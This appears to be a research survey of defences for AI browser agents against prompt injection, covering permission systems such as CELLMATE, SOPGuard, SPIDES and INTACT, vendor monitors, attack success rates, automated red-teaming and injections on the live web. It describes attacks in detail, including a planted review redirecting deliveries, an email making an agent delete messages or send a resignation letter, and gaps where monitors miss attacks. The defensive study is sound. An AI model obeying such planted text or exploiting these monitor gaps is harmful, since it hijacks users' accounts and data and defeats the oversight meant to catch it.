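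Even the full design is coarse, because once the shop is read-writable, the agent may do anything there that the user's session allows. Agent Origin Sets would probably have stopped the theft from Hacker News, since that site was unrelated to the GitHub issue. But they would not stop a planted review from making the agent change the delivery address at the shop where the review appears.

### CELLMATE: checking the request

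CELLMATE, proposed by Meng and colleagues, works within a single site by checking what the browser sends over the network. An order or an address change normally takes effect only when the browser sends an HTTP request, a structured message, to the site's server. Unlike a click, the request identifies the operation, and it is the same whichever button triggers it and wherever that button is on the screen. On the software site GitLab, for example, a POST request (the kind that submits data) to the URL for SSH keys adds a new login credential to the user's account.

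The prototype is a Chrome extension that intercepts every request from the agent's browser session. It looks up each request in a table, then allows it, blocks it, or runs a small test first. Because the extension runs in the browser rather than in the agent, it works with any agent.

To fill in the table, CELLMATE needs a description of what each request does on each site. Websites would publish this in an *agent sitemap*, a file that names every security-relevant request on the site. In the example sitemap for Amazon, a GET request to the cart page is ViewCart, a POST request to the cart is UpdateCart, and a POST request to the final checkout URL is PlaceOrder. The site's developers, or a trusted third party such as a company's administrator, then use these names to write policies. Each policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it under a condition.

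Take a user who asks the agent to look at their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars. CELLMATE handles the request in four steps:

1. *Choosing the site.* A language model reads only the user's request and predicts which sites the task needs, here just Amazon.
2. *Choosing the policies.* The model reads the request again, together with Amazon's list of policies, and picks the smallest set that is enough. It selects one policy for viewing the cart and another for purchases up to a maximum, and it fills in 50 as the maximum.
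3. *Consent.* A dialog shows the user the name of each policy, a description in plain language and the figure of 50 dollars. The user can change any of them. Once the user approves, the permissions stay frozen until the user changes them.
4. *Enforcement.* The agent starts work, and the extension checks each request against the approved policies.

No web page text enters the first two steps, so a planted review cannot expand the agent's permissions. If the review later makes the agent try to change the delivery address, the extension blocks the request because no approved policy covers it. This assumes that Amazon listed address changes in its sitemap. CELLMATE adds no protection against actions that the sitemap omits.

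Enforcing the price limit is difficult because the request that places an Amazon order does not contain the total. The total appears only on the checkout page, which the browser discards before it sends the order. The extension therefore monitors the total on the page and stores the latest value, but this value can be out of date. If the agent raises the quantity from one machine to two and checks out immediately, the page may still show the price of one. To prevent this, CELLMATE makes the agent wait until the effects of each action have settled before it takes the next.

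The sitemap also specifies which figure on the page counts as the total. In the earlier example, where the machine cost 44 dollars and delivery 7, CELLMATE blocks the order if the sitemap points to the final sum of 51 dollars but allows it if the sitemap points to the subtotal for goods. Unless the consent dialog made the choice clear, the website's developer would in effect decide whether the user's spending limit includes delivery, which the request left open.

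Meng and colleagues themselves point out that a price limit alone also leaves a gap. A hijacked agent could check out one 49-dollar cart and then another, spending 98 dollars while keeping each order under a 50-dollar limit. The user meant to allow only one such order, so the rule must also limit the number of orders. CELLMATE can count matching requests and stop at a preset maximum, but the counter is optional, so someone has to foresee the need for it. A user who sees "50 dollars" in a dialog may well assume that it caps total spending.

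### How well CELLMATE performed

Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies for 209 tasks: 149 on retail sites, 36 on travel sites and 24 on code-sharing sites. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model picked exactly the right set of policies in more than 94 percent of the tasks in every category.

That figure doesn't measure whether the model also filled in the right values, which a spending limit depends on. Of the 32 retail tasks that needed a value, the models got both the policies and the values right in 26, 27 and 31. A common error was to omit a value that the request only implied. Some errors gave the agent permissions it should not have had. When a user asked the agent to add a sofa under 300 dollars to a wishlist, one model gave it permission to put the sofa in the shopping cart instead. The consent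 dialog is meant to catch such errors, so the scheme's safety depends partly on whether the user reads it.

The CELLMATE paper tests enforcement with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. WASP's ready-made attacks were too weak to test a defence well, succeeding less than 17 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7 percent against the other models tested. The paper therefore assumes that the attacker already controls the agent, and uses 12 scripts that directly carry out the benchmark's 12 attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on an issue, and CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

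This is good evidence that the enforcement works, but it doesn't show how often a clever attacker would get around it, because every script needed an action that the policy forbade. The evaluation excluded WASP's Reddit attacks, which mostly aim to post phishing or harassment, because posting a comment was part of the user's task and only the content was harmful.

CELLMATE adds a modest delay. Over 30 trials, a run of 11 page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds on average without it. With CELLMATE, the run took 7.25 percent longer when the sitemap had 100 entries, 10.1 percent longer with 200, and 15 percent longer with 300. The percentage slowdown would be smaller in real use, since a browser agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

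### SOPGuard: tracking where data came from

CELLMATE checks whether a request is permitted but not what prompted it or where the data in it came from. Information-flow control, an approach from the 1970s, addresses this by labeling data and checking the labels before the data leaves. SOPGuard, the enforcement layer for BrowserOS, uses the simplest possible label, the origin of the page where the agent read the data.

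SOPGuard stores each piece of text that the agent reads and labels it with its origin. If the agent calculates or summarises something from labelled text, the result inherits the labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If they all match, the agent types. If any label differs, a pop-up names the origins involved and asks the user to approve or deny. A user who wants the agent to send a delivery address from a shop to a friend on Discord can approve.

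The weak point is deciding which site labels the agent's own writing should inherit. After an hour of browsing, the agent's context holds text from many sites, and a sentence it writes may draw on one or several of them. Labelling every sentence with every site visited would be safe, but the user would face many false alarms. SOPGuard instead has the agent's own model identify which earlier items it used. In tests with text from up to ten origins, the labels produced by GPT-5.4 and o3 had an average overlap with the correct ones of at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini did less well, so the method may not suit the cheaper models that a free product might use.

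Relying on the model here also gives attackers a second target. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* tested injections that tried both to steal data and to persuade the model that the data had come from the attacker's own page. Hand-written injections barely worked. When another model refined them automatically, the violation rate rose slightly above zero, but this took many more attempts. SOPGuard's zero violations on the standard benchmark are therefore not a guarantee. It is still a large improvement, since Atlas, running on GPT-5.5 without SOPGuard, copied private data into a hostile page in 99 of 150 runs.

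Some leaks happened without an attacker. When BrowserOS summarised a page that embedded another site and typed the summary into a text box on the page, the summary included the embedded site's data every time. The agent did not leak data this way when it visited two harmless sites one after the other, so the embedding caused the leak.

### SPIDES: labels inside the page

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that an origin is too large a unit to use as a label, because one website can hold the operator's text, strangers' reviews and the user's private details on the same page.

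In the first case, a hostile direct message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The copying took place within one origin, so SOPGuard raised no alarm, and the disclosure succeeded in all 25 runs. In the second case, a legitimate task required the agent to copy a product's name from a deals site into a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, although the transfer could not have harmed anyone.

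SPIDES therefore labels individual elements of a page. The user lists the websites they trust, and the operators of those sites mark their pages with two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether the operator vouches for the text. A shop would vouch for a product's name, for example, but not for a customer's review. A confidentiality label lists who may read the text, which for a saved card number might be only the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything from a site outside the list as public and untrusted.

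The main model doesn't receive most of the risky text. On a page with a product name, a review and a saved card, it receives the name, but placeholders such as "var_2" replace the review and the card. It can send a placeholder to a second model that has no tools, for example to summarise the review, but the summary comes back as another placeholder. The main model can also retrieve the hidden text, but the software then marks the model's whole context as untrusted or narrows the set of permitted readers for the rest of the task.

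Two conditions then decide what the agent may do:

- *Trusted action:* no untrusted text has influenced the model's context or the content of the action.
- *Permitted flow:* the site that would receive the data is among the permitted readers of everything in the action and in the context.

A click, a navigation or a submitted form on a trusted site must meet the first condition, because the user may have an account there. Filling in a field without submitting it needs to meet only one of the two conditions, as does any interaction with an untrusted site. SPIDES always allows the agent to read a page and always blocks it from running code in one. If an action doesn't meet the required condition, SPIDES asks the user.

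In the social network case, the hostile message made the context untrusted. The agent could still type the email address into the profile field, because the address and the field belonged to the same site. But publishing it required clicking "Save changes", which the first condition blocked.

If the agent reads the reviews directly to choose the coffee maker, its context becomes untrusted, and the rules then require the user's approval for every click at the shop. The agent can avoid this by choosing on price and specifications, which come from the shop, and passing on a summary of the reviews for the user to read.

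### What SPIDES achieved, and at what cost

To test the system, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed a very strong attacker. In most attacks, whenever hostile text reached a model, the test software replaced the model's output with the steps the attacker wanted. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five recent models, while 53 to 73 percent succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was not designed to stop attacks within one site.

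The zero depends on the labels being correct, which they were because the researchers wrote them, and on the simulated user never approving a step that an attacker had influenced. SPIDES required an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, so a real user would have more chances to make a mistake.

The effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. These completion rates combine the paper's separate results for two kinds of task:

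| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

SPIDES lowered performance by 5 to 11 percentage points for three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 improved because Anthropic's safety filters often stopped the unprotected agent when it saw login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid some of that material from it. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated price of a task, from $0.17–$0.66 to $0.37–$1.42.

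SPIDES protects mainly against attackers. When no untrusted text has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data to any site, on the reasoning that no attacker could have chosen the destination. An honest mistake, such as an email to the wrong recipient, would pass both conditions.

### Planning one element at a time

The three research systems described so far all need something from outside the page, whether a sitemap, a label or the model's own account of its sources. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) presents INTACT, which instead uses the page itself to work out who created each element and what the element can do. INTACT runs on an unmodified browser and requires no cooperation from websites.

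First, INTACT records which script created or changed each element as the page loads. Browsers do not keep this record, so if an advertiser's script writes a button into a shop's page, the browser treats the button as the shop's own. On 1,270 real home pages, the browser's ordinary method missed 58.7 percent of the elements that third parties had created or changed. Iqbal notes that this weakens Chrome's plan to hide unrelated frames from the agent, because text an outside script writes directly into the main page carries that page's origin.

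Next, INTACT shows the model one element at a time. For each one, the model receives the user's request, that element's own text and a bare list of the operations chosen so far, and it can only choose whether to click, type into or select that element. A note that tells the agent to press the button below it has no effect, because the model cannot choose the button while it is shown the note. The surrounding software also rejects any action that the element doesn't support, such as a click on plain text, and asks the user before acting on anything a third party created.

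Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow injected instructions, so the test measured the design rather than the model's resistance. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1 percent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 percent of the attacks produced a step on the attacker's element, and each of those steps would have triggered a consent request to the user. Such requests would be fairly rare in normal use, since 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks involved no third-party element.

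The method is slow, averaging 55 model calls and 83 seconds to plan a task on one page, compared with one call and 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Running the calls in parallel could save much of that time. The method is also less capable. Iqbal estimates that isolation disrupted 3.7 percent of tasks, but a language model acting as judge rated 10 percent of INTACT's plans unsuitable for the task, against 4.9 percent of the conventional planner's. The judge rated plans for single pages, not completed errands. INTACT's planner also cannot compare values across elements, so it could not find the cheapest of three coffee makers on a results page.

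### What stands in the way

Only Agent Origin Sets are part of a mass-market product. The other four are research prototypes, and CELLMATE and SPIDES can give their full protection only if websites cooperate. Meng and colleagues expect sites to publish agent sitemaps because developers already maintain similar files and want to protect their users. Iqbal is more sceptical because websites have been slow to adopt even established security measures. Iqbal's view seems better founded. Meng and colleagues themselves argue against a rival approach, in which websites offer agents a dedicated interface, because the web took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections widely. Their sitemaps require less work from each site but still need wide adoption.

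*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which can filter requests only by hostname when it has no sitemap. This blocked five attacks that crossed to another domain, but it couldn't distinguish between operations on the same site. COBRA also accepts a generated sitemap if the user reviews it first. An administrator might do that, but few consumers could judge a list of network requests.

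A lighter proposal, *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026), would have websites only publish rules for agents in a standard file. It deliberately prescribes no enforcement, partly because smaller sites could not afford it. The file would help a well-behaved agent avoid forbidden actions, but it would not restrain a hijacked one unless the site added its own checks. SPIDES would require the most work from site operators, who would have to label the text inside their pages and keep the labels accurate as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare this work to adding accessibility information, but errors matter more here because a private detail with a missing label is treated as public.

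Fixing rules in advance also requires a specific enough request. CELLMATE rejects "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't identify a shop. The models correctly predicted no site for 96 to 99 percent of such requests, but they sometimes guessed, for example choosing Sony's website for a question about a Sony television. Refusing is the safe response, but it rules out a common use of agents, which is looking around several shops the user hasn't thought of. Chrome's design allows this by adding sites during the task, but it has to rely on a model to judge which sites belong.

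How the agent reads a page also matters. SPIDES replaces text in a structured description of the page and was tested only with agents that read such descriptions. An agent that works from screenshots, as Operator did, would receive the review as pixels, so the software would have to find and cover the right area of the image. CELLMATE avoids this problem because it examines requests, not what the agent sees. It does have a weakness with WebSockets, the continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, because their messages often have private formats that an outside program cannot interpret.

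Harm is hardest to prevent when the agent does exactly what the rules allow. If a task includes posting a comment, a rule can limit the agent to one comment on one page, but the comment may still contain a phishing link or the user's home address. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* reports two attacks of this kind, in which the agent sent the authorised request and only the meaning of the free text was wrong. No fixed check on the request could distinguish it from a legitimate one.

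## How often do hostile pages get past the model and its monitors?

When fixed rules permit an action, safety depends on two defences trained on examples. Developers train the model to ignore instructions it finds in web pages, and they add monitors, which are separate models or classifiers that check what the agent reads or is about to do. Neither defence is guaranteed to work, so developers measure both by attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. Published rates range from zero to more than three-quarters, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

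### Training the model

Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude on simulated web pages with planted instructions. Claude earns a reward when it identifies these instructions and refuses to comply, even if the text sounds official or urgent. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and adds spotlighting, a technique that directs the model to put the user's instructions ahead of anything on the page.

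Training made OpenAI's Operator harder for hostile pages to fool. OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had each fooled some earlier version of the model. The model fell for 62 percent of them without any defence, 47 percent with written instructions alone, and 23 percent after training. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a version of its o3 model, which fell for 20 percent, or about one scenario fewer.

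These rates don't predict how often a hostile page would succeed in ordinary use. Every scenario had already worked against an earlier model, which makes the test harder than a random sample of attacks. But OpenAI knew all 31 scenarios in advance, and a real attacker can write a new attack.

Developers can't just train the model to ignore all instructions on a page, because users often want the agent to follow some of them, such as the steps for returning a parcel. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email that appeared to come from the user asked the agent to fill in a survey. Operator asked the user whether to go ahead. This is sensible, but it leaves the user to spot the attack.

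### Monitors that read the page

Operator's injection monitor checked the current screenshot and paused the agent if it detected a possible injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, in which testers act as attackers. The monitor caught all but one, a borderline case that failed against Operator anyway. OpenAI later called the monitor the primary layer of defence against injection.

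The 99 percent figure applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about. After one red-teaming session produced new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 percent in a day. Such fast updates are an advantage, but the first attacker to use a new technique faces the monitor as it was before the update.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If an errand takes 50 screens and false alarms occur at random, about 15 percent of errands would stop for no reason. OpenAI reported 90 percent precision, meaning nine in ten alarms on its test set were genuine. The proportion would be far lower in everyday browsing because attacks are rarer. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one.

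Chrome and Claude in Chrome also scan what the agent reads. Chrome's classifier checks each page while the planning model works, and it blocks actions based on content it classifies as deliberately targeting the model. Parker acknowledges it can't catch everything. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes "probes" that scan the content returned when Claude reads a page or opens an email. When a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and check with the user if needed. This interrupts the user less than Operator's automatic pause did, but it relies on the model the attacker is trying to mislead.

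### Monitors that check the action

Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model built with Gemini, checks each action the planning model proposes against the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects an action, it gives the planning model feedback for another attempt. After repeated rejections, the planning model can return control to the user.

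This isolation protects the critic from manipulation by text on hostile pages. In the GitHub attack on Operator, a critic isolated like Chrome's would not have seen the planted text. It would have compared a visit to Hacker News with a request to look into a GitHub issue, and the mismatch would have been good grounds for rejecting the visit.

The same isolation prevents the critic from detecting some attacks. Suppose a user asks for a coffee maker under $50, and a fake review leads the planning model to choose a poor one at $49. Adding it to the cart matches the user's request, and the critic can't detect the review's influence because it never reads the reviews.

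Parker doesn't specify what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's label or the text the agent plans to type, some of it may come from the page, and an attacker could then influence the critic indirectly. Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic "directly".

The critic also needs a specific goal to compare actions against. If the user asks the agent to review their email and do whatever is necessary, almost any action in the inbox could seem to serve that goal. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users against such broad requests because they make it easier for hostile content to influence the agent.

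Anthropic's action classifier also compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Unlike Google's critic, it receives the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The screenshot could help it detect that a page doesn't match the agent's description, but also exposes it to hostile text visible on the page. It is hard to tell which design works better because Parker gives no success rates for Chrome's defences.

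### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's published attack success rates come from different tests, so the drop from 23.6 percent in August 2025 to less than 0.08 percent in 2026 does not show a 300-fold improvement.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports the August 2025 test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safety mitigations, 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. With mitigations, the rate fell to 11.2 percent, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic ran the tests in autonomous mode, in which Claude asked for fewer confirmations. That mode was experimental at the time, but automatic approval is now the default in Claude's side panel.

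Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack specific to browsers, such as hidden form fields. Its mitigations reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7 percent to zero. Anthropic had developed mitigations with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well the mitigations would work against attacks it had not thought of.

In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks that the model encountered, 8.0 percent succeeded without safeguards and 1.4 percent succeeded with the newest safeguards. These rates are per attack, and the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded is probably much higher, but the published chart doesn't show it.

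The November results also cast doubt on the earlier safeguards. In August, mitigations halved the attack success rate on Anthropic's own set of cases. Against the adaptive attacker, the safeguards from the original launch reduced the rate only from 13.8 to 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 8.0 to 7.6 percent for Opus 4.5. A defence can therefore do well on a fixed list of attacks and still give little protection against an attacker who tries variations.

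The figure of less than 0.08 percent comes from Anthropic's help page and applies to Claude Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards. The page describes "internal testing that combines known effective attack techniques", which sounds like how the November attacker worked. But it doesn't give the number of attempts or say how Anthropic counted successes, so the two results may not be comparable.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent. By the summer of 2026, attacks in Anthropic's original test no longer succeeded against its newest models, so Anthropic replaced the test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

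| Test | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025: 123 fixed cases | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025: adaptive attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Help page: internal test | Opus 4.8 | Not given | Less than 0.08% |
| 2026: stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with safeguards from November 2025 |
| 2026: stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

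With the best safeguards available in November 2025, Opus 4.5's rate was 1.4 percent on that month's test and 16.7 percent on the later one. Anthropic also changed the software around the model, the model's reasoning settings and the grading method between the tests, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who relied on the 1.4 percent figure in November would have greatly underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker.

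Comparisons within the 2026 test are more reliable. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 failed about a fifth as often as Opus 4.5 against attacks of the same standard, which is good evidence that the model itself has improved. With probes and the action classifier, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and 0.3 percent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were of low severity. The company designed the test, the defences and the grading, so the result will not be independent evidence unless an outside team repeats it.

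### One attempt and many attempts

Even a low success rate can be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Taking 0.08 percent as the rate per attempt, that chance is about 7.7 percent over 100 attempts and 55 percent over 1,000. At 1.4 percent per attempt, it is about 76 percent over 100 attempts.

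Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure can improve the next attempt, which raises the risk above the formula's estimate. But some situations are much harder to attack than others, which lowers the risk below the estimate. Suppose half of all attempts succeed on one page in ten, and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate is 5 percent, so the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts on a page will almost certainly succeed. In fact, this is true only for the one vulnerable page in ten.

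Several published results can be compared with the formula because they give the rates for both one attempt and many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat took its figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, and *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

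| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every measured rate is below the prediction, which suggests that differences between situations mattered more than any learning by the attacker. This may not hold for a more capable attacker. The measured rates still rise steeply with more attempts, and a single-attempt rate of 4.7 percent would be very misleading for a model that fails 63 percent of the time after 100 attempts.

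Opus 4.6's vulnerability also depends heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. A model's low rate in one product is therefore weak evidence that its rate will be low in a browser.

Other companies' models did worse than Claude in the comparison that Schneier quotes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. These figures come from a general injection test of models, and browser products built on these models may have monitors that would stop some of the attacks.

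An attacker can reach many agents by writing a single hostile review. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.08 percent chance of following its instructions, the expected number of hijacked agents is eight, whether or not the failures are independent.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

Developers can also repeatedly attack their own agents to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI built an automated attacker from a language model and trained it with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections that work against the agent in Atlas.

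OpenAI's attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as though it had encountered the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection and tries again, often several times, before committing to a final version. OpenAI trains the attacker on its successes and failures, so it gets better at finding attacks. It has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

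In one example, the attacker placed a malicious email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its instructions as genuine, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI says the automated attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps and found strategies that human testers had missed.

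OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that worked and released the updated model to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve the monitors and the model's instructions. The company did not publish success rates before and after the update, so the benefit is hard to judge. The training covers only attacks that the automated attacker can find. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did, and it now collects attacks from both.

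OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view the same month, according to Tech Digest, and advised organisations to focus on reducing the damage from attacks. Fixed limits on what the agent can do help reduce that damage.

### Tests by outside researchers

Outside researchers have shown that the companies' tests leave out important kinds of attack. Most of the tests cover hidden or planted instructions, but a website can also deceive an agent in the ways it would deceive a person.

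*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier research overlooked this risk. It describes 20 attacks, some drawn from ordinary web fraud and others specific to language models, and the researchers built 18 of them. They found that ten traditional web threats can return, often in a more harmful form, when an agent acts on content from an untrusted page. They also tested 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors and found that they carried over. This is evidence that the problem isn't limited to one product, though it doesn't give a rate to compare with Anthropic's.

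An injection monitor may not help against an imitation login page, for example, because the page might contain no instructions to the agent, only a logo and two empty fields. The agent might fill them in because logging in looks like a normal step in its task. *WAAA!* describes this as a confused deputy problem, in which the agent can't distinguish the steps of its task from a web attack.

*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* tests whether agents reveal private data on websites that contain no prompt injection, hidden text or manipulative design. The researchers generated simple websites with thirty ways of drawing out this data, then tested them on twelve recent models in three kinds of agent software. They found that these plain websites could induce agents to reveal sensitive data. Their system can produce thousands of such sites in a few hours, so an attacker could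 try many versions with little effort.

Outside tests of finished products have also produced worse results than the companies' own figures might suggest. In the SOPGuard tests, Atlas leaked private data in most runs, although its model was newer than the one OpenAI had hardened in December 2025. Zenity's demonstrations of account takeovers show that protection is incomplete, but not how often it fails.

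Some outside results support the value of training. Three of the agents that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested resisted plain instructions on a page. Simple attacks that worked on early agents may therefore fail today, though a determined attacker still has a chance.

### Injections on the live web

Laboratory tests assume that the agent has reached a hostile page. Researchers have only begun to study how often real users' agents reach one.

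Google searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It filtered the pages for typical phrases, used Gemini to separate attacks from articles about attacks, and then had people review the results. Many of the real injections were harmless. Some were pranks that told AI systems to change their tone, and others were meant to promote a business or keep AI systems off a site.

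A small number of hostile pages tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files from the user's computer. Google found these attempts unsophisticated and saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025. Many of the attempts looked like experiments by individual site owners.

Google found that malicious injections on web pages rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few cases or many. SecurityWeek called this a rise in malicious "attempts", which is accurate if an attempt means placing text on a page. Google did not count how many agents read or obeyed the text. The archive it searched also leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, so the figure doesn't cover injections that reach agents through users' email.

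Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarmed. It reported that attackers were actively using injections in attacks, and it identified 22 techniques for constructing or hiding them. Some pages were designed to trigger unauthorised payments, destroy data or extract sensitive information. In the most elaborate example, the page for a fraudulent military glasses advert contained 24 injection attempts. These were aimed at AI systems that review adverts, though, and Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed system.

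Unit 42's evidence shows that criminals are trying the technique, but not how much harm they have done. The team ranked attacks by what the attacker seemed to want, partly because it had little information about which ones succeeded. An instruction to delete a database therefore counts as critical even if no AI system would follow it. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat.

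Forcepoint, another security company, found the same injection templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Estimating the risk to users requires knowing how often agents encounter injections, how often they obey them, and what damage results. The web scans offer partial evidence about the first, and laboratory tests about the second. The companies that run the agents are in the best position to measure all three. OpenAI looks for attacks across its services, and Anthropic adds attacks from real-world monitoring to its training library, but neither company reports in its account of this work how many users' agents attackers have hijacked.

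## Which steps should the agent return to the user?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all expect some attacks to get past their models and monitors, and their agents also make mistakes when no one is attacking them. All three therefore return some steps to the user, but they choose different ones. In Chrome, for example, Google leaves the final click on a purchase to the user, while Anthropic's published rules have barred Claude from buying anything.

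### The four responses in Operator

OpenAI's rules for Operator separated tasks (the goals a user sets) from actions (the steps the agent takes towards them). OpenAI rated both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result. In its example, a user asks for new shoes, and the agent searches, goes to the checkout and completes the order. The wrong shoes would frustrate the user, so the rules required a safeguard for placing the order.

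Operator had four responses to a sensitive task or action:

- *Takeover.* The user entered passwords and payment details and solved CAPTCHAs.
- *Confirmation.* The agent asked for approval before placing orders, sending emails and deleting calendar events. Asked to clear out a folder of notifications, Operator selected the emails and then checked with the user before deleting them.
- *Watch mode.* The user has to supervise while the agent works. On email and financial sites, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
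- *Refusal.* The agent declines the task even if the user would approve every step. Operator refused banking transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job applicant.

These responses suit different kinds of risk. A takeover keeps secrets from the agent, because OpenAI took no screenshots while the user typed. A confirmation works when most of the risk is in one click, such as placing an order. An agent working in an inbox could disclose something private at many points, so OpenAI wanted the user present throughout. It had the agent refuse tasks where it considered a mistake too serious for a confirmation to be enough, and described this caution as suited to an "early stage".

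Watch mode is the weakest of these protections for the effort it demands. Software can check that the user is still on the page, but not that they are following what the agent does. The user also has to watch for as long as the agent is on the site, which removes much of the reason for using an agent.

### How later products divide the steps

ChatGPT agent kept all four responses and extended watch mode, which stayed on for the rest of the task once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in bank account. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes takeovers and confirmations for the new product but no watch mode. Constant supervision would make little sense there, because the agent can keep working after users close their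 own computers.

The equivalent rules for the other two products are in Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

| Step | ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | ChatGPT Work | Chrome auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a banking or medical site | Watch mode in a signed-in bank account | Permission for any new site, by default | Confirmation | Confirmation for financial sites |
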